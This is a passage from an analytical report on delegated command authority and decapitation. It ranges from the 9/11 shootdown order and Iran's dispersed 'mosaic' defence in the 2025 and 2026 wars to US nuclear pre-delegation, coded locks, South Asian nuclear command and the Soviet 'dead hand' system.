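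The hijackings of 11 September 2001 tested the American arrangements with almost no warning, and one of the day's most effective orders came from well below the Cabinet. At 9:42 a.m. Ben Sliney, the national operations manager at the Federal Aviation Administration's command centre, learned from news reports that a plane had hit the Pentagon. He then gave an unprecedented order for every aircraft over the country to land at the nearest airport. About 4,500 aircraft landed without incident, according to the 9/11 Commission's *We Have Some Planes*.

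Relocation went much worse. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism chief, said afterwards in ABC News' *'Shadow Government' Readies for Next 9/11* that the continuity plans had proved inadequate. Headquarters staff got stuck in traffic leaving Washington, and many took a long time to reach their alternate sites. Vice President Dick Cheney did not relocate that morning. Edelman (2017), in *It's Too Much Time to Lose*, describes going to the White House bunker to tell Cheney he should move to a secure site. Cheney was reluctant because he wanted to stay in contact with President George W. Bush, who had been in Florida. This was a sensible reason to stay, but officials thought a hijacked plane was approaching the building.

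The order to shoot down hijacked planes shows how an instruction can get lost even when a country's leaders are all alive. Officers had understood that only the president or the defence secretary could order an attack on an airliner. Shortly after 10:10 a.m. a military aide told Cheney that a hijacked aircraft was 80 miles away and asked for permission to engage it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Gave Order to Shoot Down Jets*, Cheney agreed, and agreed again when the aide put it at 60 miles. The plane was United 93, which had crashed in Pennsylvania at 10:03. The reports reaching the bunker were based on its projected path.

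Joshua Bolten, the deputy chief of staff, then suggested that Cheney call the president to confirm the order, and Cheney did so at 10:18. Cheney said that Bush had given him permission in an earlier call. The Commission's staff found no record of that call, American RadioWorks' *The Shootdown Order* reports, and Bolten had heard nothing about it. The earlier call matters because a vice president has no place in the military chain of command while the president is able to serve. If it happened, Cheney was passing on a presidential order, but otherwise he gave the order himself and got approval a few minutes later.

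At 10:31 the order reached the air defence centre in New York State that controlled the fighters over Washington and New York City. In a recording from its operations floor, included in American RadioWorks' *The Hijackings*, one officer read out a message that the vice president had cleared them to shoot down planes that did not respond, and the controllers replied that their director of operations was saying no. The centre's commander did not pass the order on. Philip Zelikow, the Commission's director, told RFE/RL that this was because the commander did not understand its implications. Other officers said that the pilots had no specific target. The pilots were told to identify aircraft by type and tail number.

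At 10:39 Cheney told the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, that the pilots had the order and that he understood they had already shot down a couple of aircraft.

Other fighters were taking off from Andrews Air Force Base, just outside Washington, at the request of the Secret Service. Their pilots had permission to fire at their own discretion. They belonged to the District of Columbia's Air National Guard, and one of its members explains in an oral history on Bunk that its chain of command did not run through the air defence headquarters, which had no means of knowing that the unit was available. The unit also had no rules for such a mission. Bush and Cheney later told the Commission that they had not known about these fighters. The pilots who the leadership thought had its order did not have it, and the Andrews pilots had wider permission to fire than the leadership knew.

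It is hard to blame the officers who held the order back. By then all four hijacked planes had crashed. At about 10:30 Cheney authorised an attack on another suspicious aircraft a few miles from the White House, which turned out to be a medical helicopter. The order did not say how sure a pilot should be, or who would choose the target. FEMA now expects a written delegation to include conditions and limits of this kind. Later that month the Pentagon gave two Air Force generals standing authority to have an airliner shot down if there was no time to reach the president.

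### Iran's mosaic defence

Military units have used delegated authority for much longer than civil ministries, but Iran has tried to organise a large part of its defence around it. The idea originated in 2005 with Mohammad Ali Jafari, a general in the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which operates alongside Iran's regular army to protect the regime. Jafari had fought in the war with Iraq in the 1980s and watched the United States destroy Saddam Hussein's government in 2003. He wanted the Guards to be less centralised, closer to the provinces and better integrated with the Basij, a volunteer militia, according to *Mosaic Defense and Dispersed Command* (2026), a Small Wars Journal paper by two Brazilian military researchers.

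Jafari, who led the Guards from 2007 to 2019, divided them into 31 commands, roughly one for each province. Each was supposed to be able to keep operating if it lost contact with Tehran, using its own supplies and commanders and following general directions given in advance. The arrangement is called a "mosaic" because it is meant to survive the loss of some of its pieces.

The plan was mainly for a land invasion. The regular army would meet the invaders first, near Iran's mountainous borders. The Guards and the Basij would then attack the invaders' supply lines and ambush them in the cities. Delegation suits this kind of fighting because a commander who knows his own province needs few orders to recognise an invading column, and his mistakes do mostly local damage. Delegation is less suited to long-range missiles, because a missile crew can bring another country into the war.

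Iran has not published the standing instructions. The best public description comes from the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, quoted in The National's *Iran's 'mosaic defence'*. He said early in the 2026 war that units were "independent and somewhat isolated" and were acting on general instructions given in advance. This suggests that units could open fire without a new order and choose their own timing, but how much freedom they had over targets is unclear. Araghchi also had good reasons to exaggerate their independence, since doing so signalled to the enemy that killing more leaders would be useless and made Tehran look less responsible for what the units hit.

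The written doctrine did not help Iran much in June 2025, when Israel set out to kill the country's top commanders in the first 48 hours of a twelve-day war. Iran began firing back on the night of 13 June and launched somewhere between 370 and 550 ballistic missiles and more than a thousand drones in twelve waves. Small Wars Journal describes the later waves as smaller and less coordinated. Israel's destruction of many launchers may explain most of the decline, but the article suggests that the deaths of so many commanders also contributed.

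### Iran after 28 February 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel struck the compound in Tehran where Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, was meeting his senior security officials, and killed him. *After Khamenei* (Vatanka, 2026) lists four others who died in the campaign's opening attacks: Abdolrahim Mousavi, the chief of the armed forces' general staff; Mohammad Pakpour, the commander of the Revolutionary Guards; Aziz Nasirzadeh, the defence minister; and Ali Shamkhani, the secretary of the Defence Council.

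Iran had spent twenty years dispersing its provincial commands, but then gathered its most important people in one well-known building. Khamenei had largely moved into underground bunkers and changed them often. Giustozzi (2026), in *Managing chaos*, writes that Khamenei still wanted proper meetings with senior colleagues now and then, and did not want to put them through the indignity of being led through the tunnels. Vatanka wonders whether Khamenei had also become careless because he was ready to die a martyr. Embassies in the region had begun evacuating the day before, so there was reason to think an attack possible.

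Iranian forces fired back the same day. According to Giustozzi, who had sources inside the Guards, the first day's attacks were limited, probably as a warning in case Trump wanted only a brief exchange. After Iran confirmed Khamenei's death, its forces expanded the war to Gulf oil installations and the Strait of Hormuz. Over the following days, missiles and drones hit targets in Israel and several Gulf states, caused casualties, grounded flights and disrupted the world economy. By late May, Small Wars Journal judged that Iran had kept up operations on several fronts far better than in 2025, although Israel believed it had disabled a significant share of Iran's launchers.

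Public evidence is too thin to establish how accurately individual units fired. A falling rate of fire would also be hard to interpret, because units could be firing less to save missiles or because they had lost their launchers. Giustozzi's sources said that the Guards were using missiles sparingly to outlast an American campaign that Trump expected to take several weeks.

The civil succession also worked quickly. Article 111 of the constitution gives the supreme leader's powers to a temporary council of three, which formed within hours: the president, Masoud Pezeshkian; the head of the judiciary, Gholam-Hossein Mohseni-Eje'i; and a senior cleric, Alireza Arafi. The Assembly of Experts, a body of 88 clerics, many of them elderly and scattered around the country, chooses the permanent successor. Vatanka doubted at the time whether they could meet under bombardment. Early reports that they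 had chosen Khamenei's son Mojtaba were disputed, partly because many clerics had missed the meeting. Vatanka (2026) reports in *Decapitation strikes unlikely to topple Iran's regime* that Mojtaba was supreme leader by 18 March.

Meanwhile, real power was moving elsewhere. Pezeshkian, who formally shared command of the armed forces, tried to take a bigger part in running the war, but Giustozzi writes that the Guards asked him to focus on saving what he could of the civil administration.

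### What the central leadership gave up

According to Giustozzi, the Guards' headquarters handed command to the separate branches, such as the navy and the missile force, which then delegated it further down. Small teams left their barracks and kept changing where they met, which made them hard to bomb but must also have made them hard to supervise.

Control over targets mattered most in the Gulf. Several Gulf governments had lobbied for peace talks before the war, and Qatar had been fairly friendly to Tehran. Attacking them left Iran diplomatically isolated. Araghchi's remark suggests that isolated crews were following old instructions, while Giustozzi presents the attacks as a deliberate choice by Guards officers who had never liked Khamenei's attempts to improve relations with Saudi Arabia. Probably both were true to some extent. The leadership wanted a regional crisis, and local units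 had enough freedom that foreign governments deciding whether to retaliate couldn't tell which strikes Tehran had approved.

Units that can fire without orders from the capital may find it harder to stop than to start. A unit can begin firing when it sees that the capital is under attack, but it has no similar signal that the war is over. In 2025 Iran launched its last wave just minutes before the ceasefire, which suggests that somebody could still tell the crews when to stop. In 2026 a ceasefire order would have had to reach teams that were hiding from their enemies, and the teams would have had to believe it. Politics at the top was also an obstacle. Trump claimed within days that Tehran had asked for talks through intermediaries, while a foreign ministry official complained to Giustozzi that Ali Larijani, a politician the Guards trusted, was undermining any negotiation by saying that Iran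 was too weak to negotiate.

Delegation let Iran's allies act without orders, which also left them free to stay out of the 2026 war. The armed groups that Iran supports across the region had coordinated targets and timing during the war in Gaza. A source close to Hezbollah told The National that in 2026 they had no joint command room, only a "shared understanding" of the risks. In the first week of the war, Hezbollah joined the fighting, some Iraqi factions carried out a few attacks, and the Houthis in Yemen did nothing.

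### Why the Iranian state survived

Small Wars Journal argues that Iran put its mosaic doctrine fully into practice only in 2026, although the doctrine already existed in June 2025, when Iran's fire became ragged. Even if that is right, comparing the two wars does not show what delegation achieves, because too many other things had changed. The 2025 attack came as a surprise, whereas in 2026 Iran had watched a huge American build-up and had time to prepare. Iran also had easier targets in 2026. Short-range missiles that cannot reach Israel can reach the Gulf states, and Giustozzi notes that Israel was not hunting for those missiles.

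Iran's underground missile bases, large stockpiles and mountains would have helped it under any system of command. It also helped that Iran's enemies bombed it but did not invade in the months these accounts cover, since air strikes alone rarely remove a government whose security forces remain loyal. The Guards had strong reason to stay loyal because they would have lost the most from the regime's fall. The constitution also supplied an interim leadership that officials could cite when they insisted there was no vacuum.

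There is some doubt about how decentralised the war effort was. Giustozzi's sources told him that Pakpour's death had little effect, and he suspects that the Guards had a hidden command structure ready. They also said that the plan for retaliation changed twice in the first days. Thirty-one commands working from old instructions could not easily have changed plan together. The Small Wars Journal article describes coordinated fire across several fronts as proof of the mosaic's success, but a mosaic would be expected to lose coordination. A small surviving centre that nobody could find would explain these facts at least as well as devolved command would.

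Delegation most plausibly got Iran through the first hours or days, when the top commanders were dead and their replacements were still working out who was in charge. After that, secrecy, stockpiles and the Guards' cohesion probably mattered more. The doctrine was designed to wear down an invading army, which Iran did not face in this period.

### What larger samples say about removing leaders

Researchers have collected many cases because one war is not enough to show whether killing leaders works. Their main difficulty is that attackers do not choose targets at random. Assassins are more likely to target leaders in unstable countries, which may be heading for upheaval anyway.

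*Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2009) compares assassinations of national leaders with attempts that failed. Because luck largely determines whether an attack kills its target, the comparison helps separate the effects of a leader's death from those of the politics that led to the attack. In 1939, for example, Hitler left a Munich beer hall about thirteen minutes before a bomb exploded there. The data run from 1875 to 2004 and include 251 attempts in which the attacker used the weapon, 59 of which killed the leader. A country was about 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat was assassinated than after an attempt failed. Assassinations of democratic leaders made no such difference. Weaker evidence suggested that killing a leader makes small conflicts worse and helps to end large wars.

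This is the best-designed study of states, but it measures what kind of government follows an assassination, while planners need to know whether ministries and armies keep working. Most of the assassins were individuals or small domestic groups who killed one person, whereas the strike on Tehran was a foreign attack that also killed much of the high command. Even with the 13-percentage-point effect, most autocracies remain autocracies. In Iran, American intelligence expected the regime to survive the first weeks weaker but more hardline, with the Guards in greater control.

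In *The Political Consequences of Assassination* (2008), Zaryab Iqbal and Christopher Zorn studied assassinations of heads of state between 1952 and 1997. They found that assassinations caused the most unrest where succession was informal and unregulated. This supports having a written succession rule, although countries with clear rules tend to be more stable in other ways too.

In *Bombing to Win* (1996), Robert Pape examined 33 air campaigns, from the First World War to the Gulf War of 1991, and concluded that bombing works when it convinces an enemy that its military strategy will fail. He was sceptical of attacks on leaders because leaders are hard to find, their successors may continue the war, and communications are difficult to cut completely. The evidence on decapitation is slim, because few of those campaigns seriously attempted it and the best-known attempt, against Saddam Hussein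 in 1991, missed him. Russia did kill the Chechen leader Dzhokhar Dudayev with a missile in April 1996, and his fighters retook their capital, Grozny, that August. Iran is now a much larger case in which a successful strike did not produce a surrender in the first weeks, which fits Pape's argument.

The other well-known studies are about armed groups. Jenna Jordan's *When Heads Roll* (2009) found little benefit in removing their leaders. Patrick Johnston, in *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012), and Bryan Price, in *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012), disagreed.

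| Study | Cases | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 298 removals of leaders, 1945–2004 | Groups that lost leaders and groups that did not | No extra chance of collapse overall; large, old, religious and separatist groups held up best |
| Johnston | 118 attempts in 90 campaigns against insurgents, 1975–2003 | Successful and failed attempts | Successful removals made it more likely that the war ended and the government won, and violence fell |
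| Price | 207 terrorist groups, 1970–2008 | Survival of groups with and without the loss of a leader | Groups that lost a leader were more likely to end, but the effect faded with age and was gone after about twenty years |

The studies disagree partly because they define success differently. Jordan asked whether a group became inactive within two years, while Price also counted groups that ended later. Governments may target the leaders of the toughest groups, which would make removal look ineffective in a simple comparison. Johnston's comparison is the most convincing of the three because, like Jones and Olken's, it accounts for this problem.

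None of the three can be applied directly to a state. Price argues that terrorist groups suffer from losing a leader because they are secretive, violent and held together by personal loyalty, which makes succession hard to arrange. A state has offices, salaries, written rules and a population used to obeying whoever holds the post, so by his reasoning it should cope better. The Islamic Republic was also 47 years old, large and religious, and groups with those features were the hardest to break in Jordan's data. Iran's survival is therefore unsurprising, although this reasoning rests only on an analogy between such groups and states.

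These studies also do not separate leaders who had delegated authority before they died from those who had not, so they cannot show how much delegating beforehand helps. Iran's two wars, eight months apart, come closest to that comparison, but too much else differed between them. For example, the United States took full part in the second war from its first day.

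## Giving commanders nuclear launch authority in advance

An Iranian missile crew acting on its own could bring a neighbouring country into the war, but a commander acting alone with nuclear weapons could start a war that kills hundreds of millions of people. Even so, from the 1950s the United States allowed several commanders to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach the president in time. This arrangement, called pre-delegation, gives named commanders advance permission to use the weapons under stated conditions without a new order.

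### The always/never dilemma

Governments want nuclear weapons that always fire when the proper authority orders it, even after a surprise attack, and never fire otherwise. The conflict between these aims is known as the always/never dilemma. Requiring a code from the president prevents a rogue officer from firing a missile, but it also prevents a loyal officer from firing it if the president is dead. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, add a third aim of keeping nuclear weapons under tighter civilian control than conventional ones.

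Giving commanders launch authority in advance matters most when orders stop arriving. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, describes a force as failing safe if its crews cannot then fire, and as failing deadly if they can.

Fear of decapitation pushes a state to ensure that its nuclear weapons can always be used, because an enemy who expects one strike to prevent all retaliation has a reason to try it. American studies repeatedly found that such a strike might work. Burr (2012), an editor of declassified nuclear documents, quotes a secret Pentagon report from 1960 that called the command system "fragmented, inelastic, fragile, and highly vulnerable". A 1978 report found that a president in Washington during an attack could either command the forces until he was killed or try to escape.

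Missiles also left presidents less time to decide. In a document from the National Security Archive, an official recalls that the time they expected to have fell from three or four hours to about fifteen minutes. The official thought even fifteen minutes was unrealistic, since a submarine could attack without warning.

Daniel Ellsberg studied nuclear command for the research institute RAND before he leaked the Pentagon Papers. He spent much of his later life campaigning against nuclear weapons, but in Fresh Air's *'Nuclear War Planner' Reflects On The Cold War* (2017) he called delegating launch authority almost essential, because otherwise a single bomb on Washington would prevent retaliation.

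### Eisenhower's permission for air defence

President Eisenhower first gave commanders advance authority over nuclear weapons for shooting down bombers. In February 1955 a panel of scientists under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recommended nuclear warheads as the main armament of American air defence. A nuclear blast could destroy a bomber that an ordinary missile would miss. The panel also wanted the armed forces to be authorised to fire these weapons at once, since there might be no time to ask the president after radar picked up the bombers. It thought the danger to people on the ground was slight because the warheads were small and would explode high up.

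Eisenhower signed the authorisation on 18 April 1956. It was meant to be secret, but General Earle Partridge, who commanded the continental air defences, told a magazine about it in September 1957. The National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010) reports that his disclosure caused little reaction until *The New York Times* repeated it a year later.

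### The instructions of 1959

In May 1957 Eisenhower approved broader guidelines, which also covered attacks from the sea, attacks on American forces abroad and retaliation for a nuclear strike on the United States. They took effect only in late 1959, after the Pentagon and the State Department had agreed on detailed instructions and Eisenhower had approved them.

Concern about allies caused part of the delay. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes a June 1958 meeting at which Secretary of State John Foster Dulles warned that the instructions would leak and that allied governments might try to restrict American weapons or expel American forces. Eisenhower replied that only six or seven top commanders would read them, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. The two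 departments then made the use of nuclear weapons to defend forces abroad subject to any agreement with the host country.

The declassified memoranda went to the heads of the Atlantic Command, the European Command and the Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers and missiles. According to Feaver and Geers, up to seven commanders had advance launch authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations.

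The White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964) is the clearest summary of what commanders could do. In it, McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, set out four cases after Johnson had renewed the instructions in nearly the same form.

| What has happened | Must the commander try to reach the president? | What he may attack |
|---|---|---|
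| Nuclear attack on the United States from air or space | Not if the delay would make it impossible to stop | The attacking aircraft or missiles |
| Missile attack on the United States from the sea is imminent | Not if the delay would make it impossible to stop | Military targets at sea |
| Nuclear attack on the United States, for retaliation | Yes, by every effort | The Soviet Union |
| Major assault on major American forces abroad or at sea | Yes, by every effort that does not cost him his command | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

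The last case included non-nuclear attacks. Burr points out that the European commander could have responded with nuclear weapons if Soviet-led forces had overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks and artillery.

An "attack" had to be an immediate and vital military threat to the United States or to major American forces, but this was vaguer in practice than it sounds. In *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, a White House review of the 1958 draft, James Lay, who ran the National Security Council's staff, noted that a single submerged submarine trying to enter a major American port would count. The draft also let commanders assume that an unidentified submarine or aircraft making an attack was communist. Lay asked whether it might belong to a Middle Eastern country instead.

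### How a commander was to confirm an attack

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* allowed retaliation only if a nuclear attack had occurred, "as authenticated through prescribed procedures as approved by the President". Those procedures are still secret.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* requires the commander to try all available means of communication to find out whether an attack has happened, and to identify those means in advance. He may assume that the United States has been attacked only after establishing that communications are impossible. A complete loss of communications could therefore count as evidence of an attack, which fits poorly with Eisenhower's demand that a commander should know "in fact" that one had occurred. Censors have removed most of the memorandum, so it may contain further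 conditions.

The instructions required commanders not to assume the authority "through accident or misinformation", and to use nuclear weapons only in grave necessity. The authority lapsed as soon as a commander could communicate with the president or someone empowered to act for him. This rule made sense if the president had been cut off, but it would also have returned control to a captured president whom an enemy put on the telephone.

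Eisenhower edited the drafts of the instructions himself to tighten them. In November 1959 he asked Thomas Gates, soon to become defence secretary, to brief the commanders so that they would all understand the instructions the same way.

### Admiral Felt and the Pacific outages

Eisenhower did not want his commanders to pass the authority on without his approval. According to the National Security Archive, at a meeting in December 1958 he gave the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe as an example of someone who should not receive it without that approval. Ellsberg says that the authority was passed on without Eisenhower's approval in the Pacific.

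In *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts* (2009), Ellsberg recalls joining a Navy-sponsored study group in 1959 that visited every command post in the Pacific. He says he learned that Admiral Harry Felt, the Pacific commander, had delegated his own launch authority to subordinates in case they lost contact with him. The links between Washington and Hawaii and between Hawaii and the western Pacific each failed about once a day on average. If Ellsberg is right, routine faults regularly met one of the conditions for nuclear use, and a fault during a crisis could have looked like an attack.

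Ellsberg's best-known example is the air base at Kunsan in South Korea. The officer in charge told him he would send his planes off if he thought they were in danger. The pilots were supposed to circle at a meeting point and return if no order came. Asked what they would really do, the officer said most would probably come back, but if one went ahead, the rest might as well follow. Ellsberg also says he found no message for recalling planes once they had an authenticated order to attack. Under the Atlantic instructions, however, the commander was to warn bomber crews that they might be recalled.

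Ellsberg was right that Eisenhower had delegated nuclear authority. The Press' *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'* (1977) reports him telling journalists this two decades before the government released documents that proved it. But he appears to be the only witness to Felt's delegation, and a storm left him unable to recover the notes he had hidden. His account has also changed. In 1977 he said that officers down to the rank of major had presidential authority, but later he said that Felt had passed authority down and that the officer at Kunsan believed he could launch his planes.

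The 1957 guidelines allowed delegation only down to the commanders of numbered armies, fleets and air forces. Felt may therefore have had grounds to include the commander of the Seventh Fleet, perhaps with Eisenhower's approval, but not the head of a single air base. It seems plausible that Felt delegated to some subordinates, although nobody has produced the order. The Kunsan story is good evidence of what one officer thought he could do, and his belief would have been dangerous whether or not he had the authority.

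### Kennedy, Johnson and afterwards

In January 1961 Bundy warned President Kennedy that a subordinate who could not reach him might start a "thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Ellsberg, who had briefed Bundy that month, told Democracy Now! that the delegation of launch authority shocked him. Kennedy still left it in place through the Berlin and Cuban missile crises.

The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, turned against the policy, at least for a time. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) reports that in January 1963 he worried that a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack. He concluded that only the president should decide to launch. But in March 1964 he recommended that Johnson approve the updated instructions, and Johnson did.

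That autumn Barry Goldwater, the Republican presidential candidate, spoke publicly about delegation, and Johnson denied that any such authority existed. Bundy advised him to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson did not correct the record.

By 1968 a plan called Furtherance provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president had been killed in an attack or could not be found. Feaver and Geers write that in October of that year, advisers recommended that President Johnson allow a response against only one of the two countries, and that a conventional attack be answered without nuclear weapons. Until then, the United States could apparently have destroyed a country under the plan even if that country had taken no part in the attack.

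The later history is unclear. The government reportedly planned in 1976 to revoke some or all of the delegations, but the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair found that delegation in some form lasted until at least the late 1980s. Both could be true if the government revoked only some of the delegations or a later president restored them. Hayes (2026), in *US Strategic Command on Nuclear Weapons & Laws of Armed Conflict*, describes an internal email from 2017 that bases authority over nuclear release on the legal rules of presidential succession. This suggests that the official plan for a president's death is now succession, but a secret delegation could still exist alongside it.

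### A worked example

Suppose a president gives launch authority to ten commanders, each with a 30 per cent chance of surviving an attack and a 0.1 per cent chance of acting wrongly in a crisis. These figures are invented. If the commanders' fates are independent, the chance that all ten die is 0.7 to the power of ten, or about 3 per cent, so the chance that at least one can retaliate is about 97 per cent. The chance that none acts wrongly is 0.999 to the power of ten, which leaves about a 1 per cent chance that at least one does.

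| Commanders with authority | At least one can answer an attack | At least one acts wrongly in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 83% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 97% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 2.0% |

Giving the first few commanders launch authority in advance greatly raises the chance of retaliation. Going from ten commanders to twenty adds only three percentage points to that chance but doubles the risk of a wrongful launch.

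The two columns also apply to different numbers of crises. If one crisis in a thousand brings a real decapitating attack, then over a thousand crises, ten commanders with launch authority would secure retaliation in that one and cause a wrongful launch in about ten others. Delegation could still be worthwhile if it made enemies much less likely to attack, but for that they would have to know or suspect that it existed.

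Errors may also share a cause. Suppose that a convincing false alarm reaches all ten commanders in 1 per cent of crises, that each then has a 10 per cent chance of acting wrongly, and that they make no other mistakes. Each commander's overall risk is still 0.1 per cent. The chance that at least one acts wrongly falls to about 0.65 per cent, because the errors tend to fall in the same crises. But the chance that two or more act wrongly rises about sixtyfold, from 0.0045 to 0.26 per cent. Two launches are harder to explain to an enemy as one officer's mistake, and each commander may take the other's launch as proof that the war is real.

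A shared cause can also make the original estimate far too low. The 0.1 per cent might come from exercises in which the radios worked. If 5 per cent of real crises bring a blackout that looks like an attack, and each commander then has a 20 per cent chance of acting wrongly, the chance of at least one wrongful launch is about 5.4 per cent. More warning equipment will not necessarily help. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2018), too many sensors can make both missed attacks and false alarms more likely, because their readings may conflict and they may share a fault.

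### Coded locks and flying command posts

Permissive action links, which are coded locks built into nuclear weapons, are the opposite choice to giving commanders launch authority in advance. A crew cannot arm a locked warhead without the right code and has only a limited number of attempts to enter it. Kennedy ordered the locks for American weapons in NATO countries in 1962. Narang stresses that they delay unauthorised use but cannot prevent it for ever, since someone with enough time and skill might get round them.

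A president who keeps all the codes cannot delegate launch authority in practice, because a commander with written permission but no code cannot act on it. Feaver and Geers conclude that a commander with delegated authority must have everything needed to give a valid order. He can then also make an unauthorised order look genuine to everyone below him. If ten commanders hold the codes, the weapons are still protected from thieves and junior officers, but not from those commanders.

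Officers responsible for ensuring that weapons can always be launched when ordered may resent the locks. Blair, who had served in a missile launch crew, wrote in 2004 that the Strategic Air Command had set the codes on its Minuteman missiles to all zeros until the 1970s. The Air Force has denied this. American missile submarines had no such locks during the Cold War, so their crews could physically launch without a code from outside.

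Airborne command posts can preserve central control without delegating it to commanders around the world. A plane in flight is hard to find and can relay orders after bombs destroy the headquarters on the ground. From February 1961 to July 1990, the Strategic Air Command always had one in the air with a general on board, under the code name Looking Glass. A separate aircraft was available for the president.

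The weakness of the president's plane was that he might not reach it. Burr cites official findings that nuclear explosions could destroy both the helicopters meant to collect him and the plane itself. Someone aboard a command plane must also have the authority to give orders. If the president and his successors are dead or out of reach, that person has to be an officer with delegated authority. The plane therefore reduces the number of people who need such authority but may not remove the need.

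Keeping command links working through a nuclear war is also expensive. President Reagan's budget for 1983 included more than $14.7 billion for command, control and communications, whereas Feaver and Geers describe delegation as essentially free.

### India and Pakistan

India's public position is close to the "never" side. In January 2003 its government announced that only the civilian political leadership could authorise nuclear retaliation, through the Nuclear Command Authority. It also said it had approved alternate chains of command for retaliatory strikes, but did not say who was in them. India has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, so it can wait longer for an order than a country that might need them on the battlefield.

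Pakistan has not promised to refrain from using nuclear weapons first, because it relies on them to deter invasion by India's larger conventional forces. Its officials have said publicly that control remains central, under a National Command Authority chaired by the prime minister. Narang expects central control to weaken early in a war. In peacetime, Pakistan is thought to store warheads apart from their missiles. If the Indian army mobilised, Pakistan would probably assemble its short-range Nasr missiles and move them towards the front, where crews might be physically able to fire them without the required permission.

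Feroz Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier, has suggested that at least these missiles must "fail deadly", meaning that crews could still fire them if communications break down. India has a reason to attack those communications, and Narang cites a retired commander of India's nuclear forces who suggested it would. Such an attack could leave India facing missile crews whom nobody in Islamabad could stop from firing.

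This is an inference from Pakistan's strategy, and neither country publishes its wartime procedures. Narang also distinguishes the ability to fire from the authority to fire. Eisenhower gave his commanders both, while Pakistan might hand over only the ability. Narang suspects India may also hand over the ability early in a conflict, despite its public position, and thinks China would wait until very late.

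### Whether the risk was worth taking

The political scientist John Steinbruner argued in *Nuclear Decapitation* (1981) that decapitation was a serious danger. He estimated that as few as fifty nuclear weapons could probably destroy the ability of the United States to direct its forces to any coherent purpose. Some submarine and bomber crews could still retaliate and badly hurt the attacker, but nobody could coordinate them or negotiate an end to the war. He therefore thought protecting the command system was more urgent than buying more missiles.

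Burr asks whether such fears were exaggerated. Little is known about Soviet targeting plans, and American forces might have sunk the Soviet submarines that would have had to fire at close range. A Soviet leader also could never have been sure that every American commander would obey the rules and do nothing. These doubts are reasonable, but they do not resolve Steinbruner's worry about ending a war, because delegation makes retaliation more likely without making it any easier to stop.

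Blair's main concern was speed. In *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993), he argued that fragile command systems led both superpowers to prepare to launch quickly, before an attack could destroy their ability to respond, and that this made a mistaken launch more likely. He later campaigned to take missiles off high alert. Opponents reply that in a crisis both sides would race to put them back on alert, and that whichever side was behind might be tempted to strike. Blair's proposal would be safer if command posts and some weapons could survive a first attack, because then neither side would need to hurry.

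Feaver's position is harder to classify because he and Geers argue both for and against delegation. They consider it better than relying on the presidential line of succession, which may take too long and put someone in charge who knows nothing about nuclear war. Delegation also lets a president decide in advance exactly what commanders may do. They regard orders given under this authority as lawful because the president's advance instructions stand in for those the president would have given at the time. That argument may be harder to defend once the president who signed the instructions is dead and the commanders have nobody to act for.

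The main objection to giving commanders this authority in advance is that it relies on the honesty and judgment of a few officers. Curtis LeMay, who ran the Strategic Air Command until 1957, told a presidential commission that year that he would destroy Soviet bombers on the ground if he saw them massing for an attack. None of the four cases in Bundy's summary would have allowed that. Presidents also seem to have been reluctant to carry out the war plans they inherited. Kos finds in *A Sobering Duty* that most were horrified by the plans and tried to avoid using nuclear weapons, so a general following the plan might launch an attack that the president would have refused to order.

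Feaver and Geers find the case for delegation stronger for defensive weapons, which must be used within minutes and would explode mostly over North America. But these weapons were widely scattered and made up as much as a fifth of the American arsenal in 1961. During the Cuban missile crisis, senior defence officials wanted to answer a bomber attack with conventional weapons and did not realise how much their air defence plans relied on nuclear ones.

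The same crisis produced the best-known case of a subordinate holding back. On 27 October 1962, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine that was out of contact with Moscow and carried a nuclear torpedo. By Ellsberg's account, the captain and another officer decided to fire it, but Vasily Arkhipov, a more senior officer who happened to be aboard, refused. Accounts differ on how close they came to firing and on what Moscow had authorised. If Ellsberg's is right, a rule requiring several officers to agree prevented a launch, as a lock would have, but only because Arkhipov was on that submarine.

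## Arranging retaliation after the leadership is gone

Eisenhower dealt with the risk of decapitation by authorizing a few senior officers in advance to retaliate. Soviet leaders wanted the same certainty of retaliation but were unwilling to delegate their authority. Blair (2014) writes that pre-delegation was anathema in a political culture built on control from the top. Soviet leaders turned instead to a dead hand, an arrangement that starts or permits retaliation when signs suggest that an enemy has destroyed the leadership. Britain leaves sealed letters with its submarine commanders for much the same purpose, and North Korea addresses such retaliation in its laws.

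Anyone planning such an arrangement has to decide who activates it, what counts as proof that the leaders are gone, who makes the final decision, and how to stop it.

### How Perimeter worked

The Soviet system was code-named Perimeter. Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* dates the start of work on it to 1974, following the journalist David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*. Hoffman told Daily Kos in 2009 that Soviet leaders came to fear decapitation in the late 1970s, as NATO prepared to put Pershing II missiles in Europe. The missiles arrived in West Germany in December 1983. Kremlin planners then expected only ten to fifteen minutes between a radar warning and impact, according to Thompson's *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009). The project was nine years old by then, so the Pershings made it more urgent but cannot have been the original reason for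 it.

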